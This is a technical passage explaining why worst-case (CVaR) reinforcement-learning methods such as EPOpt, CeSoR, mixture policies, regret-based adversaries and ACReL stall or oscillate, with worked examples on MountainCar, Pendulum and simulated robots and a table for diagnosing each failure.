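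None of the six tasks combines a sparse reward with continuous actions. A MountainCar whose engine can push with any force up to its limit would do so, and a Pendulum with only three torque levels would add a second task with dense rewards and discrete actions. If sparse rewards cause the stall, EPOpt should fail on this MountainCar and work on this Pendulum.

The variation between runs is also consistent with training stalling by chance, but this variation is not limited to tasks with sparse rewards. At MountainCar's default values, EPOpt with PPO averaged 74.4% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which would fit one run failing completely and four reaching 93%. On Hopper, which has a dense reward, it averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 47.5, which would fit two runs failing completely and three reaching 98%.

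EPOpt did far worse with A2C, succeeding in 2.5% of default episodes, compared with 78.1% for A2C alone. EPOpt with A2C also scored zero on Pendulum, and neither sparse rewards nor discrete actions can explain that result because Pendulum has dense rewards and continuous actions.

EPOpt with A2C may stall because it makes too few updates. Packer and colleagues let plain A2C update the policy after runs of 5 to 15 steps, while EPOpt has to finish 100 episodes before it can select the worst ones, so it gets only 150 batches from 15,000 episodes. A2C normally makes one update per batch, whereas PPO goes over each batch several times. Packer and colleagues tried learning rates up to ten times higher for EPOpt with A2C, but this may not have been enough. Selecting the worst episodes can't have caused any failure in the first 100 batches, because EPOpt used every episode in them. A run that keeps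 all episodes throughout would show whether A2C can learn from so few batches.

On CartPole, EPOpt's plotted training reward drops after 10,000 episodes. Packer and colleagues explain that the curve averages only the worst tenth of episodes from that point, so the drop doesn't show that the policy got worse.

### A noisy gradient and mixture policies

Worst-case training can also fail when the kept returns differ. Greenberg and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver, and each update used the worst 1% of 400 episodes (α = 1%). The episode at the threshold has a weight of zero, so only three of the four kept episodes determine the update's direction. Estimates from three episodes vary a lot, so successive updates can point in very different directions. Although the reward is dense, ordinary CVaR training ended with a worse CVaR than training on the average return.

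Sampling hard conditions reduces this noise. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes only from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value, which is at least a hundredfold reduction at α = 1%. A real sampler achieves less because it can only approximate that distribution. In the driving task, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the two other methods.

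Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, keep more of the data by splitting the policy in two:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s).

The first part, π′, learns from the CVaR gradient. The second, πⁿ, learns to maximize the average return from all recorded episodes, including the successes that CVaR training discards. A learned weight w(s) between 0 and 1 sets how often the policy uses π′ in state s. Because πⁿ reaches the goal in some episodes from early on, fewer returns are identical and the CVaR gradient is less likely to vanish.

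In a version of the guarded maze, ordinary CVaR training failed and the mixture learned the long path. The mixture had a large advantage, however, because Luo and colleagues gave it a policy already trained to maximize average return on this task. They then tested simulated robots that earned reward for moving away from the start and received random rewards in one direction. With ordinary CVaR training, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant stayed near the start, while with the mixture they moved away from the random rewards. Ordinary CVaR training did work for an inverted pendulum.

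The robot results don't support sparse rewards as the cause, because the robots are rewarded for distance, which is a dense reward. They also show that continuous actions aren't enough to make worst-case training work. But each update for HalfCheetah and Ant used only 15 episodes with α = 20%, so the algorithm kept the worst three, and at most two of those had a nonzero weight. Luo and colleagues note that a plain policy gradient does poorly on these robots even when it maximizes the average return. Ordinary CVaR training uses that gradient, whereas the mixture learns πⁿ with a stronger algorithm, which may explain part of the mixture's advantage.

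Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture suits tasks that require caution only in some states. A driver, for example, needs caution near other cars but not on an empty road. A change in physical parameters often doesn't separate states this way, because a robot's extra weight is present at every step.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

CVaR has a second formula that suggests a simpler remedy:

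CVaR(π, α) = the maximum over k of { k − E[ max(k − G, 0) ] / α }.

The best k is the α-quantile of the policy's returns. Luo and colleagues describe an older approach that fixes k in advance. With k fixed, training maximizes the average of min(G, k), so every return G above k counts as k.

If all 50 successes in the MountainCar batch with 50 failures at −200 return −140 or better, then with k = −150 each success counts as −150 and each failure as −200. Subtracting the average of −175 gives each success a weight of 25 and each failure a weight of −25. All 100 episodes contribute, and the update moves the policy towards the hilltop. Reaching the hilltop in fewer than 150 steps does not increase an episode's weight, so training does not sacrifice reliability for speed.

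If the cap k is −200, every capped return is the same and training stalls again, while a cap of 0 changes nothing and the method maximizes the plain average. Getting the best possible CVaR requires k to equal the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, which nobody knows before training. An engineer could still choose k based on the task, for example by using the return for the slowest acceptable time.

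### When infeasible conditions fill the kept set

If the training range includes infeasible conditions, every episode EPOpt keeps can be a failure, even when the policy reaches the goal under every feasible condition. Suppose EPOpt keeps the worst ten of 100 episodes. For such a policy, the next table shows how often infeasible conditions produce at least ten failures, which is enough to fill the kept set.

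| Share of infeasible conditions | Chance that they fill the kept set |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 15% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.998 |

With a sparse reward, a policy learns nothing from a batch whose kept episodes all fail. This happens even more often while the policy still fails under some feasible conditions, because those failures have the same return as the unavoidable ones. Lowering the kept fraction gradually only delays the stall. Once that fraction falls below the infeasible share of conditions, almost every large batch gives a gradient of zero. In MountainCar's random version, infeasible conditions make up only about 0.6% of the range, so they cannot explain EPOpt's results there.

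A dense reward keeps the gradient from vanishing but may direct training at the wrong conditions. The speed cap makes it impossible to swing up the rod of length 0.5 and mass 5 from rest. A policy can still earn slightly more reward by holding that rod a little higher, so worst-case training would keep updating on it instead of on a rod that is difficult but feasible.

A sampler that favors low-return conditions makes the problem worse, because infeasible conditions have the lowest returns. This did not happen in the guarded maze, where the long path was open in every episode. For a range of masses or torque limits, engineers should remove conditions that a calculation proves infeasible before using such a sampler.

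Training on the average tolerates infeasible conditions much better than worst-case training does. If every policy gets −200 under a condition, its episodes add only random noise to the average gradient. They waste simulator time, but the feasible conditions still contribute to the update.

### Choosing conditions by regret

Dennis and colleagues train an adversary to choose conditions where the policy has high regret instead of low return, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing infeasible conditions. But it has to estimate regret by comparing the policy with a second agent, and sparse rewards make that estimate unreliable.

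Suppose a feasible MountainCar condition has a return ceiling of −120, and the policy always fails there, scoring −200. Its true regret is 80, but if the second agent also fails, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for a condition both agents have mastered. A difficult but feasible condition therefore gets no training until the second agent solves it at least occasionally.

Minimax regret training can stall even when regret is calculated exactly. In an invented example, a robot carries either a light or a heavy load and has to act before it can tell which, so every policy has a regret of at least 50 with one of the loads. The robot's current policy also does poorly on a slippery floor, where better training could remove all its regret.

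| Condition | Regret now | Regret after the floor is mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | 50 | 50 |
| Heavy load | 50 | 50 |
| Slippery floor | 40 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 50 |

Mastering the floor doesn't lower the largest regret, so the worst-case objective doesn't reward it. An adversary that always picks the highest regret would train the policy only on the two loads, where the policy can't improve any further. Training on the average would reward progress on the floor immediately.

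One solution is to minimize the largest regret first, then reduce regret under other conditions without letting the largest rise again. This requires knowing that the largest regret can't go below 50, and a stalled training run doesn't prove that. Mixing in episodes drawn at random from the whole training range is simpler and gives the policy some practice with the floor, though it no longer optimizes minimax regret exactly.

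### Opponents that keep changing

In adversarial training, a second learning program, the adversary, makes the task harder while the policy learns. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the adversary a budget, η, that links it to CVaR. The adversary can change the probabilities of chance events during an episode, but the
product of the factors by which it raises the probabilities of events that occur cannot exceed η. Suppose a gust that topples a robot has a 5% chance at some step. With η = 10, the adversary can raise the chance to 50%. If the gust comes, the remaining budget is 1 and the adversary cannot raise any more probabilities.

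At the equilibrium of this game, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the policy has the best possible CVaR at α = 1/η. For example, if the only chance event is the draw of the condition, a budget of η = 10 lets the adversary make each condition at most ten times as likely. Its most harmful choice puts all the probability on the worst tenth of conditions, so the policy's expected return becomes its average over that tenth, which is CVaR at 10%.

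The game has the same weakness as EPOpt when rewards are sparse. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's return. If the adversary makes every MountainCar episode fail, the policy always gets −200 and the adversary always gets 200, so neither has a gradient. Training then stalls with a failing policy, because the adversary can't increase its reward by making the task easier.

Adversarial training can also cycle instead of converging. Godbout and colleagues note that each player's objective keeps changing because its rewards depend on the other player. Suppose the return is x × y, where a positive x means that the policy takes long strides and a positive y means that the adversary chooses a floor with good grip. The policy raises the return by giving x the same sign as y, and the adversary then reverses the sign of y. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and update their values simultaneously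 with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. After 100 updates, they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start.

To counter this, Godbout and colleagues let the adversary make several updates for each update of the policy. In the stride example, suppose y must stay between −1 and 1 and the adversary finds its best response before each policy update. The return is then −|x|, and the policy moves steadily towards x = 0. But a faster adversary can make the sparse-reward problem worse, because it may make every episode fail before the policy has learned anything.

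Training logs can help distinguish these three failures.

| Failure | Returns used for the update | Behaviour of the updates | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | All equal | Close to zero | A larger kept fraction, a fixed k above the failure return, or a denser reward |
| Noisy gradient | Different | Direction changes at random between batches | More episodes or a sampler for hard conditions |
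| Oscillating adversary | Different | Policy and adversary repeatedly undo their earlier changes | More adversary updates per policy update |

Increasing the batch size is a useful test when the cause of a stall is unclear. It reduces the error in a noisy gradient, but it does not stop the two players from cycling, and it makes escaping a tail barrier even less likely.
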